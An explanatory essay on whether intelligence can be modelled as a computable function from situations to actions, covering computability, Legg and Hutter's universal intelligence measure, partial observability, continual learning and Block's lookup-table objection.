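# Is intelligence a computable function from situations to actions?

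## The claim, its parts and its sources

In artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that receives information from its surroundings and acts on them. Chess programs, robots, thermostats and people are all agents in this sense. In much of the field's theory, an intelligent agent is modelled as a mathematical function that takes in the agent's situation and returns an action. The better those actions turn out on average, the more intelligent the agent. Because engineered agents are computers, theorists usually add that a program can compute the function, and many assume that a program could in principle compute the agent's world too.

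In one sentence, the claim is that intelligence is a computable function from situations to the actions with the highest expected return. It contains five premises:

1. Intelligent behaviour is a function. For every input there is a fact about what the agent does, or about how probable each of its actions is.
2. The input is the state of the environment: a description of the environment at one moment that is sufficient for predicting what follows from each action.
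3. The quality of the behaviour is its expected return, the probability-weighted average of the total reward it brings.
4. The function is computable. Some step-by-step procedure finds its value for every input.
5. The world in which the agent acts is computable too.

A person can accept some of the five and reject others. For example, a roboticist can agree that behaviour is a function but object that a robot receives only camera images, not the state of its surroundings. Someone who suspects that physics contains uncomputable processes can still agree that every program on an ordinary computer behaves computably.

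### Functions and the procedures that compute them

A function pairs every permitted input with exactly one output. Doubling, for example, is a function that pairs 3 with 6 and 10 with 20. The function is the pairing itself, not the method used to compute it. *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of Russell and Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (1995), illustrates this with the square-root key on a calculator. The input is the number the user types, and the output is the number displayed, accurate to 15 decimal places. One could write this function out as an enormous table, with 1.048808848170152 in the row for 1.1, but the calculator can use a short program instead. The program starts from the guess 1 and repeatedly replaces each guess z for the root of x with z − (z² − x)/(2z). For x = 1.1, the guess moves to 1.05 and then to about 1.0488095, which is within a millionth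 of the answer.

A function is computable if an algorithm can find its value for every input in finitely many steps. Any function with finitely many inputs and outputs is computable, because a program could contain a table of all its values. Russell and Norvig put the table for a chess-playing agent at about 35^100 entries. That table is too large to build, but it is finite, so the function is computable. Computability rules out some functions only when the inputs have no maximum length, as with the record of everything an agent has seen and done so far.

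The British mathematician Alan Turing gave the standard account of what counts as a step-by-step procedure. Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, modelled his machine on a person calculating with pencil and squared paper. A Turing machine has a tape divided into squares, each blank or bearing one symbol, and a finite list of internal conditions. It scans one square at a time. Its current condition and the contents of that square determine what it writes or erases, whether it moves one square left or right, and which condition comes next. One of Turing's examples has four conditions and prints 0, 1, 0, 1 without end on alternate squares. In the first condition it prints 0 and moves right, in the second it only moves right, in the third it prints 1 and moves right, and in the fourth it moves right and returns to the first.

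Turing argued that a human calculator can compute nothing that a Turing machine can't, because a person can tell apart only finitely many symbols and states of mind and can take in only a few squares of paper at a glance. He conceded that such arguments are fundamentally appeals to intuition. They also concern a person following rules on paper, so extending the limit to everything that happens in nature requires a further claim, the physical Church–Turing thesis.

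### A function that no program computes

The halting function takes a program and an input for it, and returns "yes" if the program eventually stops on that input and "no" if it never does. Each pair has exactly one right answer, so this is a function, but a short proof shows that no program computes it.

Suppose a program H could correctly determine whether any program stops on a given input. Then a programmer could write another program, D, which takes the text of any program and uses H to check whether that program stops when it receives its own text as input. If H returns "yes", D goes into an endless loop. If H returns "no", D stops. If D stops when given its own text, H returned "no" and was wrong. If D runs forever, H returned "yes" and was wrong again. So no such program H exists.

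This argument descends from one in Turing's *On computable numbers*, which asks slightly different questions, namely whether a machine prints digits forever and whether it ever prints a given symbol. Turing imagined a machine that would test every machine in turn and copy one digit from each that passed. When it reached its own description, it would have to copy a digit it had not yet produced, and it would get stuck.

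The theorem rules out a single program that correctly decides, for every program, whether it stops. Programmers still prove every day that particular programs stop.

The halting function shows that a function can be well defined without being computable. It also shows that the claim's premises about the agent and the world affect each other. Suppose an environment displays one program after another and gives the agent a point for each correct answer about whether the program halts. The best behaviour in this environment is a well-defined function that no machine can compute. No machine could run the environment either, because awarding the points requires determining whether each program halts.

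### Policies, reward and expected return

A policy is the function that gives an agent's next action, or the probability of each action, for every input it may receive. A later edition of *Intelligent Agents* illustrates the idea with a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares, A and B. The cleaner observes which square it is on and whether that square is dirty. One possible policy begins like this:

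| Observed so far | Action |
|---|---|
| A, clean | move right |
| A, dirty | suck |
| B, clean | move left |
| B, dirty | suck |
| A, clean; then A, dirty | suck |

Filling in the right-hand column differently gives a different policy. Whether a policy is good depends on the standard someone chooses to judge it by. If the cleaner earns one point per clean square at each of 1,000 steps, and clean squares stay clean, no policy has a higher expected score than the one in the table. If the cleaner also loses a point for each move, the same policy does badly, because the cleaner keeps moving between the two squares after both are clean.

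Reward is a number that the agent receives at each step, indicating how well it is doing. In *Universal Intelligence*, the computer scientists Legg and Hutter (2007) use the example of a game in which two 50-cent coins are tossed and the player guesses how many heads will come up. A correct guess earns both coins, a reward of $1, and a wrong one earns nothing. With fair coins, one head comes up half the time and two heads a quarter of the time, so over ten rounds the expected return is $5 for always guessing "one" and $2.50 for always guessing "two". If each coin lands heads more than two times in three, "two" becomes the better guess. A player who does not know the bias benefits from keeping a tally and adjusting the guesses. This is also a policy, and its input is the whole game so far.

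Theorists usually compare rewards that arrive at different times by discounting them, which means multiplying each reward by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, for every step of delay. With γ = 0.95, a reward of 0.7 counts for about 0.42 if it is ten steps away and for just over 0.004 if it is a hundred steps away. The theorist's choice of γ can change which agent scores higher, even when the agents' policies stay the same. Legg and Hutter describe an agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per step, and another that explores for 80 steps, averaging 0.2, and then earns 1.0 per step. After 100 steps the totals are about 90 and 36, and after 1,000 steps about 900 and 936. If the score is a discounted average over an endless future, the explorer gets about 0.21 with γ = 0.95, well below the other agent's 0.9. With γ = 0.999 it gets about 0.94 and wins.

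### Where the idea came from

Judging a machine by what it does goes back at least to *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950), which replaced the question of whether machines can think with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a hidden machine and a hidden person and tries to tell which is which. The paper also describes a wheel that clicks through three positions, with a lever that can stop it and a lamp that lights at one position. Two tables fully describe the device. One gives the next position for each current position and lever setting, and the other gives the state of the lamp for each position. Turing pointed out that a single digital computer with enough storage and speed could mimic any machine that such tables describe.

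He qualified this by writing that, strictly speaking, all machines move continuously, and that treating a switch as simply on or off is a convenient fiction. He also wrote that, in the universe as a whole, shifting one electron by a billionth of a centimetre might determine whether an avalanche kills a man a year later. His argument was about machines and did not involve reward.

The idea of maximising an expected quantity came from decision theory, the study of rational choice. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), Russell and Subramanian traced its formal version to Frank Ramsey in 1931 and to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1947. They defined an agent as a function from sequences of observations to actions, and called this treatment fairly standard, citing a 1987 textbook by Michael Genesereth and Nils Nilsson. They helped make this notation familiar, but they criticised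 perfect rationality, the ideal usually paired with it, as a poor foundation for AI, because choosing takes time and no real agent can always choose perfectly.

Russell and Norvig's textbook brought the idea to a much wider readership. The 1995 edition has a heading on the "ideal mapping from percept sequences to actions", where a percept is what the agent perceives at one instant. The later edition calls this mapping the agent function and distinguishes it from the agent program, the procedure that runs on a physical machine and produces the actions. Many different programs can produce the same function. In both editions the input is everything the agent has perceived so far, whereas the premise takes it to be the state of the environment.

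Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which agents learn from reward, added a way of telling an agent what to aim for. Legg and Hutter adopted this approach because a goal built into the agent would limit it to that goal, and explaining the goal in words assumes too much of the agent. Explanation does not work well even on dogs, so people train them with treats, and a reward signal does the same job for any agent. In an earlier and shorter paper, *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2006) admit that a universe contains no rewards for particular agents, and that reward is an interpretation of the environment's state. They say the most accurate model would have a separate goal system between agent and environment, but they include it in the environment for simplicity.

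Most of the claim's parts appear in Marcus Hutter's *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000). Hutter starts from the assertion that most, if not all, known facets of intelligence amount to maximising some utility function. He supports this with worked cases, including sequence prediction, games and learning from examples, but does not prove that the list is complete. Decision theory specifies the best action for an agent that knows the probabilities governing its environment. For an agent that does not know them, Hutter substituted Ray Solomonoff's method of prediction, which uses every computable hypothesis and gives simpler ones more weight. The result is an ideal agent, now known as AIXI, that no program can compute.

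### The universal intelligence formula

Legg and Hutter turned this theory into a definition. They collected descriptions of intelligence from psychologists, looked for what these had in common, and arrived at "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The formal version gives every agent a score:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ in E

The symbols have these meanings:

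- π is the agent's policy. It gives the probability of each next action, given the history: everything the agent has observed, been rewarded with and done so far.
- μ is an environment. It gives the probability of each next observation and reward, given the same history.
- E is the set of all computable environments in which the total reward never exceeds 1. This ceiling keeps the sums finite and spares Legg and Hutter from having to pick a discount factor.
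- V(π, μ) is the expected return of policy π in environment μ, a number between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment in the total. Each additional bit of complexity halves it.
- Σ means that one adds up the weighted returns, and Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the resulting score, the agent's universal intelligence.

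Suppose, for example, that there were only two environments, with complexities of 3 and 5 bits and therefore weights of 1/8 and 1/32. An agent with expected returns of 0.9 in the simpler environment and 0.1 in the other scores about 0.116. An agent with returns of 0.5 and 1.0 scores about 0.094, although its unweighted average is higher.

Kolmogorov complexity measures how far one can compress a description. A string of a trillion zeros is long but simple, because a very short program can print it in a loop. For a typical random string of the same length, no program much shorter than the string itself can print it. The exact figure depends on the programming language, or equivalently on the choice of universal Turing machine. Switching languages adds at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates one into the other. Those bits matter little for very complex objects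 but can matter more for simple ones, and Legg and Hutter acknowledge that a change of machine can alter which of two agents ranks higher.

Simple environments get more weight partly for a mathematical reason. There are infinitely many environments, so equal positive weights would add up to an infinite total. The other reason is Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, almost everyone answers 10, but the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits those four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth. On an intelligence test, 10 is the correct answer, and the weights in Υ similarly give higher scores to agents that bet on simple patterns.

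Legg and Hutter check the definition against a few agents. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, scores very low because chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many, and the machine can do nothing in the others. A simple learner that records which action has earned the most reward after each observation, and usually repeats it, scores higher. These rankings match most people's sense of general intelligence, but they rest on arguments about idealised agents, and nobody has calculated the scores. They can't be calculated exactly because they depend on Kolmogorov complexity, which is uncomputable. To be certain that no shorter program produces a given string, one would have to solve the halting problem by determining which of the shorter programs still running will ever stop.

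Legg and Hutter's definition allows the policy to be anything, including an incomputable function or a human pressing buttons. They add that in artificial intelligence the agent "will of course be a machine", so its policy will be computable. This is true almost by definition for a program on a digital computer, but for a brain or an analogue device it depends on physics. Even if every machine's policy is computable, it doesn't follow that any machine can find the action with the highest expected return. AIXI, which has the highest possible universal intelligence, is not computable.

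Legg and Hutter argue that no evidence shows that a Turing machine could not simulate the universe. No law of standard physics is uncomputable in the relevant sense, they say, and no experiment calls for one that is. A computable world in this sense need not be predictable. They require only that a program can give the probabilities of events, as a very short program can for endless fair coin tosses even though none can print the results. If physics did turn out to contain something uncomputable, they expect that computable approximations would still work very well. Their argument rests on the absence of counterexamples, and it is only part of their reason for leaving uncomputable environments out of E. They also want a measure that someone could at least approximate by running tests on a computer, and no computer can run an uncomputable test.

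### Description, definition and foundation

People put the claim to three different uses, and the evidence that would justify one of them may do little for another.

A system's behaviour can be very simple and still be described as a function from situations to actions, so fitting that description is no sign of intelligence. Russell and Norvig present the notion of an agent as a tool for analysing systems and warn against using it to divide the world into agents and non-agents. A clock counts as an agent that perceives nothing and whose policy is to move its hands. So does a calculator that shows 4 after someone types 2 + 2, though they remark in the later edition that this analysis hardly helps anyone understand the calculator.

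A definition of intelligence has to say which policies are intelligent, and to do that Legg and Hutter need expected return, a set of environments and a system of weights. They treat intelligence as an effect that many different inner capacities could produce, and they ignore the agent's internal structure. A critic would therefore look for a plainly unintelligent system that scores high or an intelligent one that scores low.

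The most ambitious use is as a foundation for building AI or forecasting its progress. The latest major example is Google DeepMind's *From AGI to ASI*, in which Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) use Legg and Hutter's score as grounding for the idea that intelligence lies on a continuum. Human-level artificial general intelligence is one region of the continuum, superintelligence lies further along, and AIXI is the endpoint. They set the threshold for superintelligence at outperforming tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years. They call this framework "today's best understanding of machine (super) intelligence in the limit". Hutter and Legg are two of the paper's fourteen authors, so this assessment is not independent.

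Genewein and colleagues qualify the claim. They describe their use of the score as "not literal", and they explicitly assume that a Turing machine can simulate every physical process that uses finite resources. They compare the theory to thermodynamics, which does not by itself tell an engineer how to build a modern engine, and they accept that the theory is not the main driver of current AI. They do draw one forecast from it, that current techniques, with planning added, could reach superintelligence without a fundamental obstacle. They see some support for this because training a large model to predict text resembles a limited version of Solomonoff's method, but they judge the arguments "neither complete nor conclusive at the moment".

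## What the function takes as input: state, observation or history

The second premise is that an intelligent agent's function takes the present state of its environment as input. This is exactly true in one standard model, the Markov decision process. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) describes this model as a set of states, a set of actions and two functions. One function gives the probability of each possible next state, given the current state and the action taken. The other gives the expected immediate reward for each action in each state.

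A process has the Markov property if the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action, so that knowing what happened earlier would not improve predictions. A photograph of a chessboard does not contain enough information to serve as such a state, because a player may castle only if the king and rook have not moved. Adding a note of such facts to the photograph would make it sufficient.

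In a Markov decision process, the agent needs no memory. Ronald Howard proved that if rewards are discounted over an endless future, some policy that depends only on the current state is best from every starting point. An agent with a deadline also needs to know how many steps remain, but the state can include that number.

The model assumes that the agent always knows which state it is in. Kaelbling and colleagues contrast this with a robot in an office building, where a corridor sometimes looks like a corner. If the robot's action depended only on what it sees now, it would do the same thing in every place that looks the same. The robot's environment may well have the Markov property, but it is only partially observable, because the robot's observations are not enough to identify its state.

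### The tiger problem

Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate partial observability with an agent that stands in front of two closed doors. A tiger is behind one door and a reward is behind the other, and the tiger is equally likely to be on either side. The agent can open the left door, open the right door or listen. It scores +10 for opening the safe door, −100 for opening the tiger's door and −1 for listening. When it listens, it hears the tiger on the correct side 85% of the time and on the wrong side otherwise. Once the agent opens a door, the game starts again with the tiger in a new random position.

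Suppose the agent listens once and hears a growl on the left. The probability that the tiger is there is 0.85, so opening the door on the right has an expected reward of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5. If the agent hears a second growl on the left, the probability rises to 0.85² / (0.85² + 0.15²), or about 0.97, and the expected reward rises to about +6.7.

| Growls heard, in order | Probability that the tiger is on the left | Expected reward for opening the right door |
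|---|---|---|
| none | 0.50 | −45 |
| left | 0.85 | −6.5 |
| right, left | 0.50 | −45 |
| left, left | 0.97 | +6.7 |
| left, left, left | 0.99 | +9.4 |

The latest growl is the same in the last four rows, but the agent should open the door in only two of them. A function of the latest growl alone returns the same action in all four. An agent restricted to such functions loses at least 6.5 on average for every door it opens, so in the long run it can do no better than listen forever and lose 1 per step.

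When future rewards are discounted, the best rule is to listen until there have been two more growls from one side than from the other. An agent that follows this rule listens about 2.7 times per tiger, picks the safe door 97% of the time and gains about 4 points per tiger, or 1.1 per step. An agent that could see the tiger would gain 10 per step and would never listen, because it would have nothing to find out. The best function of the state therefore never chooses listening, the action that an agent that can't see the tiger needs most often.

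### The alternating environment

Legg and Hutter describe an environment even simpler than the tiger problem, in which the agent has to remember its previous action rather than what it heard. There are two actions, up and down, and the observation is always empty. The agent earns a reward when its action differs from the previous one, and nothing otherwise. The available reward halves at every step, which keeps the total finite.

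The best policy is to alternate between up and down. But a function of the observation always receives the same empty input, so it must always return the same action or the same probabilities. Always choosing up earns nothing, and tossing a fair coin earns half of the available reward on average. The simple learner that Legg and Hutter rank above Deep Blue also fails to learn the pattern, but it succeeds if its records cover the last two steps instead of one.

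Apart from the shrinking size of the reward, the agent's last action is a state with the Markov property in this environment. The environment never displays this action, so the agent has to remember it.

### Using the whole history

Legg and Hutter's formalism avoids both problems by making the agent a function of its whole history. This is the most general option, because the history contains everything the agent could have remembered. But the number of possible histories grows very quickly. In the tiger problem, each step adds one of three actions and one of two observations, so there are about 60 million possible histories after ten steps.

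A history also never recurs, because it gets longer with every step. Bowling and Elelimy (2025), in *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a reader can never return to the state they were in before reading the sentence. An agent therefore can't learn how good an action is after a particular history by trying it repeatedly. It has to treat some histories as equivalent and apply what it learned from one to the others. In Bowling and Elelimy's formal version, the agent sorts all histories into finitely many classes and chooses its action by class. In the tiger problem, sorting histories by how far one side currently leads the other in growls works well, while sorting them by only the latest growl works badly.

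Bowling and Elelimy conclude that expected return is the wrong standard for an agent that can't restart its world, because nobody can estimate it from repeated trials. They propose asking instead, for each situation the agent reaches, how much better some alternative policy would have done from there. They concede that this does not rank agents, because different agents reach different situations. Their objection applies to measuring expected return in practice, so Legg and Hutter's score remains well defined even if nobody can estimate it from repeated trials.

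### Using a belief state

An agent can also summarise its history as a belief state, which assigns a probability to every state the environment might be in. After each action a and observation o, it updates the probability b(s) of each state s by the rule

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) · Σ T(s, a, s′) · b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

The sum runs over every state s that the environment may have been in. T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, and O(s′, a, o) is the probability of observing o after arriving in s′. Dividing by Pr(o | a, b), the overall probability of the observation, makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Listening does not move the tiger, so for that action the rule reduces to the calculation above.

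Kaelbling and colleagues explain that a correctly computed belief state is a "sufficient statistic" for the past, meaning that no further detail of the history would help the agent predict the environment or earn more reward. The sequence of belief states also has the Markov property. The premise therefore holds in an altered form, in which the best action depends on the present state of the agent's information about the environment.

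But the agent then needs what Kaelbling and colleagues call a "complete and correct model" of how the world works. Suppose the agent hears growls from the tiger's side only 65% of the time but still assumes 85%. After hearing two more growls from one side than the other, it is 97% sure of the tiger's position, but the true probability is 78%, and it loses about 15 points on average by opening the other door. With the correct figure, it would wait for a lead of five growls.

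Once someone has solved the problem, the agent may not need to handle probabilities. Kaelbling and colleagues turned their solution of the tiger problem into a small diagram that works as a counter with five settings, from two more growls on the left to two more on the right. But they needed the model to derive the diagram, and they knew of no general limit on how large such a diagram might have to be. Finding the best policy can also be extremely hard, even with a perfect model.

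A capable agent that works directly from the history still needs knowledge of its world. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends an earlier theorem about agents that perform almost optimally across a wide range of goals. The theorem shows that one could approximately reconstruct such an agent's environment by querying the agent and recording its choices. The earlier version assumed that the agent sees the full state and never acts at random, and Cifuentes removes both assumptions.

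### What happens to learning

If a learning agent's policy is a function of its whole history, the policy never changes, although people usually say that learning changes it. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2023) splits a learning agent into two stages. A learning rule takes the history so far and selects a simpler policy, for example by setting the weights of a neural network, and that policy then chooses the action. Together, the two stages form a single fixed function from histories to actions, and only its input changes.

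Current language models can change their behaviour in response to history while their weights stay fixed. *Imitation Dominates Reinforcement* (2026) describes models whose prompt accumulates a record of earlier attempts and the rewards they earned, so their behaviour changes from one attempt to the next. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) proves that a transformer, the type of neural network behind these models, can imitate a broad class of interactive learning procedures to any desired accuracy without any change to its weights. The theorem covers interactions of limited length, and longer ones may require a deeper network. It shows that suitable weights exist, but not whether ordinary training finds them.

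Abel and colleagues placed agents in an environment that switched at random among ten sets of rules, on average once every 1,000 steps, without revealing which set was in force. A learner that kept adjusting at a constant rate earned more reward than one whose adjustments shrank towards zero. No fixed function of the latest observation is optimal in this environment, because each set of rules requires different behaviour. But both learners are fixed functions of the history, even though one never stops changing how it responds to observations.

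The redescription does lose information about whether the agent keeps learning. Abel and colleagues prove that any agent can be described as switching among simpler policies in infinitely many ways, and that whether it ever stops switching depends on which simpler policies are chosen. For example, an agent that alternates between up and down switches forever if the simpler policies are "always up" and "always down", so it counts as a continual learner. If they include "do the opposite of your last action", the same agent never switches, so it doesn't count as one.

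Abel and colleagues reply that the choice is not arbitrary in practice, because engineers choose a network and a training method, which determine the simpler policies. This is reasonable for engineered systems, but it relies on facts about how the agent works that the function from histories to actions does not contain. The redescription is harmless for a score such as Legg and Hutter's, because fast learning still raises the score by bringing higher returns. It is less helpful for finding out whether a system is learning, or which part of it learns.

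The answer can also depend on what counts as the agent. *Position* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026) discusses Cursor Tab, a program that suggests code to programmers. Its developers collect feedback and release an updated version every few hours. Each version might be a fixed policy, although the product and its training process together form a system that learns throughout the day.

### The big world hypothesis

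A function of the history or of a belief state may be too large for any real agent to hold. The researcher Khurram Javed argued in a 2023 talk, summarised by the Canadian AI institute Amii (2023), that in many problems the world is several orders of magnitude larger than the agent, so the agent can't represent the best policy however much data it receives. Javed and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, published this "big world hypothesis" in 2024. Behdin and colleagues make the stronger claim that the world is richer than any agent within it can represent.

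Even a world with constant laws may seem to keep changing to an agent that can't track its full state. For example, an industrial robot arm's movements drift as its joints wear down, even though it repeats one task and appears to face the same situation every time. Behdin and colleagues simulated a pendulum whose joint slowly rusts. A policy fixed after training eventually failed, while an agent that kept learning maintained its performance. They conclude that an agent that is too small for its world, but still receives reward, should never stop learning.

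They point out an exception to their argument. Checkers is a solved game, and a program that plays it perfectly gains nothing from further learning. More generally, a complicated world does not always require a complicated policy. Legg and Hutter imagine a very complex environment that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does, so even doing nothing is optimal. The five-setting counter would work just as well if the tiger's doors stood in a large city. To show that the best policy is out of reach, one has to show that the details the agent can't represent affect which action is best.

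An agent can fail to be optimal without doing badly. *Reinforcement Learning Beyond the Markov Property*, a lecture by Abel and Herrmann (2025), presents a 2022 theorem by Dong and colleagues that bounds how far a learning agent with limited memory can fall behind the best agent without such limits, even in an arbitrarily complex world. The bound depends on the agent's size and the environment's complexity.

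*The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) proves the strong version in one mathematical setting, where the agent is a finite part of an unbounded world that can run any computation. However large the agent is, it always faces a partially observable environment with infinitely many states. The paper also concludes that the agent should never stop learning, but this applies to an agent that seeks ever more complex behaviour that it can still predict, and does not automatically apply to agents that seek reward. The big world hypothesis is therefore plausible for open-ended tasks such as driving or running a company, but it need not hold for every task. Situations that nobody listed in advance are a separate problem, which could trouble even an agent with unlimited memory.

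Lewandowski and colleagues describe the agent by two functions. Both take the current observation and the current contents of memory; one returns an action and the other returns the new contents of memory. As long as the environment affects the memory only through the observations, applying the two functions repeatedly from a given starting memory yields a function of the history. In the version of the premise that holds, an agent's action depends on its current observation and memory, and through them on its history. It depends on the state of the environment only to the extent that the observation and memory reveal it.

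The standard of success also has to change. An agent that can't see the state shouldn't be judged against the best function of the state, and the best function of the history may be too large for it to store. If growls are right only 65% of the time, an agent that can count no higher than two can't wait for a lead of five, so it should be judged against the best policy that fits in its memory.

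## Whether intelligence lies in the function or in how it is carried out

Two different agent programs can have the same agent function. A programmer could give the two-square vacuum cleaner an enormous table with a row for every sequence of observations, or a single rule to suck if the square is dirty and otherwise move to the other square. Nobody could tell the two programs apart by watching the cleaner work, but they differ in size, speed and how easily someone could adapt them to a third square.

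Legg and Hutter's score depends only on the agent function, so any two programs that produce the same function count as equally intelligent. The philosopher Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that two such programs can differ in intelligence.

### Block's lookup table

Block's target was the view that a machine is intelligent if it has the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says to it. By "intelligent" he meant having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than someone else. His argument has five steps:

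1. People can type only finitely many different conversations in an hour.
2. A large and clever team could in principle write down a sensible reply for every point in every one of them.
3. A very simple machine could store the results. Each time the person types a sentence, the machine finds the conversation so far and prints the stored reply. It therefore has the capacity to reply sensibly to anything the person might say within the hour.
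4. This machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", because all it does is search a list.
5. The capacity to reply sensibly is therefore not enough for intelligence. Whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it.

The argument also applies to behavior other than typing. Block imagines Martians whose eyes send the brain pictures made of black and white dots. Only finitely many such pictures exist, so only finitely many sequences of them fit into a given period. A team could in principle fill in a table for a robot that acts as a Martian would in every situation. Block rules out only one kind of process and doesn't require intelligent beings to think as people do. His Martians have a very different psychology from ours and are still intelligent.

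Step 4 is the questionable one. Block supports it with the story of Jones, who plays chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves onto the other's board. Jones's play is brilliant, but once we know his method, it is no evidence of his intelligence. Block says his machine lacks the "richness" of processing that intelligence requires, but admits he can't say much about what this richness is. The step therefore rests on a judgement about a clear case rather than on a theory of intelligence.

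### The size of the table

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If there are 100,000 possible tokens and the table needs a row for every possible history of 1,000 tokens, a fairly short conversation, it needs 100,000^1,000, or 10^5000, rows. The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. Even if each atom contained another universe of that size, and each of those atoms another, it would take more than 60 levels to have an atom for every row.

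A careful team could leave out many of these rows, because the machine needs no rows for conversations containing replies it would never give. If half the tokens are the machine's, about 10^2500 rows remain. Block estimated 10^1500 strings for an hour's conversation, assuming 10^15 meaningful sentences and 100 sentences per conversation. He suggested that a version limited to Basic English, which has 850 words, might be more feasible. But that vocabulary still allows more than 10^2900 sequences of 1,000 words.

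### What the replies concede

Block argues that his machine need only be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. This is a good answer to anyone who offers a definition of intelligence and raises the most obvious objection, that no such table could exist, since a definition has to give the right result in imaginary cases too.

The size of the table still matters for judging real machines. A language model with a trillion parameters can store only a tiny fraction of 10^5000 rows, so if it converses well on a wide range of subjects, it must produce most of its replies by some means other than looking them up. Behaviour can therefore be strong evidence about the process behind it, but anyone who is reassured by that evidence already accepts that the process matters.

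Some defenders of behavioural tests openly concede that a machine's internal workings matter. Legg and Hutter describe a proposal by David Dowe and Alan Hájek that a machine should pass the Turing test only if it also has a compressed representation of the subject, which excludes lookup tables. The philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested to Block that sensible replies should count only if the machine avoids a search that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. Block pointed out that this is a condition on what happens inside the machine. He added that human brains might fail it, because they too may only postpone the exponential growth long enough to reply sensibly.

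Another reply is that the intelligence belongs to whoever filled in the table. Block agrees that if the machine makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it. This isn't true of every machine with an intelligent designer, because one that can learn and solve problems may find answers its designer never considered. But this reply also implies that two machines with the same function can differ in intelligence, and it doesn't fully explain the difference. Block imagines an identical table that came into existence through a cosmic accident. That table has no author, and it is no more intelligent than the original.

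*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later response to Block, locates the machine's lack of intelligence in its linguistic behaviour rather than its inner process. If that is right, the function view survives, but the machine's conversation must go wrong somewhere. Block replies that not knowing last week's news would not show a lack of intelligence, since an intelligent castaway would not know it either. Nor would failing when the conversation outlasts the table, since people die and nobody could pass a test that lasted 500 years. One can imagine a table that covers any length of conversation a person could manage.

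Legg and Hutter accept that a lookup table could be intelligent. They call their approach "unabashedly functional" and write that they "do not care" whether a successful agent uses a clever algorithm or a gigantic table. Their argument is that how well a machine works is what matters in practice, not that behaviour is all anyone can measure.

If there are finitely many possible observations and rewards, a large enough lookup table could come as close as one likes to the score of AIXI, the ideal agent under Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence. Total reward in each environment cannot exceed 1, so AIXI collects nearly all of its expected reward within some finite number of steps, and a table listing its actions for those steps would collect the same amount. Nobody would know how to fill in this table, but it would be almost maximally intelligent by that definition.

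That is acceptable if the score measures capability. Someone playing chess against a perfect lookup table will lose, whether or not we call the table intelligent. But Block did not mean capability by intelligence, so Legg and Hutter's answer does not resolve his question about thought and reason.

### When the right arrangement of procedures is enough

*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) counts the table's size against it. The paper defines a system's "intelligence density" as the logarithm of the number of independent outputs the system can produce, divided by the length of its description. Two outputs are independent if knowing one does not help to describe the other.

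For example, a table of all products up to 100 × 100 has 10,000 entries and takes up about 70,000 bits. The multiplication method children learn at school needs only a 10 × 10 table and some rules for carrying, about 800 bits, and it works for numbers of any length. As the numbers get longer, the density of the method grows without limit, while the density of ever-larger tables falls towards zero. In Choi's terms, a system "knows" a domain if its description stays the same length while the number of independent outputs grows without bound. This assumes unlimited scratch paper, which Choi does not count as part of the system.

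On this account, whether a system is intelligent depends on more than the function it computes over a finite range of inputs. An adding circuit built for numbers of a fixed length gives the same sums as a general adding procedure for all numbers that fit into it. But only the general procedure amounts to knowledge of addition, because the circuit needs more parts to handle longer numbers.

Choi then claims more broadly that wherever correctness can be specified, choosing the right procedures and putting them in the right order is enough for meaning. This contradicts the philosopher John Searle, who held that manipulating symbols according to rules is never enough for meaning. Choi's claim applies only where someone can separate correct outputs from incorrect ones, there is a principled way to decide which outputs are independent, and correctness does not require anything beyond the procedures,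 such as conscious experience.

Defining the right answers does not ensure that they can be computed. The definition of the halting function specifies the right answer for every program, but no combination of procedures computes it.

Suppose instead that every question has a correct answer and that a program can check any proposed answer. Then a suitable procedure always exists, because a program can go through all possible answers in order and stop at the first that passes. The search might take longer than the age of the universe, but the claim still holds. Choi sometimes means something stronger, a program that itself specifies the correct outputs. The claim is then almost true by definition, because such a program already is the right arrangement of procedures.

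Where correctness depends on taste, Choi lets a specified group of evaluators set the standard, so the result holds relative to that group. The third condition excludes much of what Searle's supporters think is missing. With these restrictions, the argument shows that the right arrangement is enough for correct performance, but not that correct performance is all there is to meaning.

Density is also an odd measure of intelligence. Choi accepts that a system can have unlimited density and still give wrong answers. The multiplication method has a far higher density in its one domain than a human brain, although it will never learn to do anything else. Choi attributes the brain's lower density to its breadth, and leaves the question of how a system acquires its procedures to future work.

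### Intelligence as efficiency in learning

The AI researcher François Chollet argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that intelligence consists of acquiring new procedures. He calls skill "merely the crystallized output of the process of intelligence". If developers know the task in advance, they can give a system as much skill as they like by building in knowledge or supplying unlimited training data. A high score is then little evidence of how the system would cope with other tasks.

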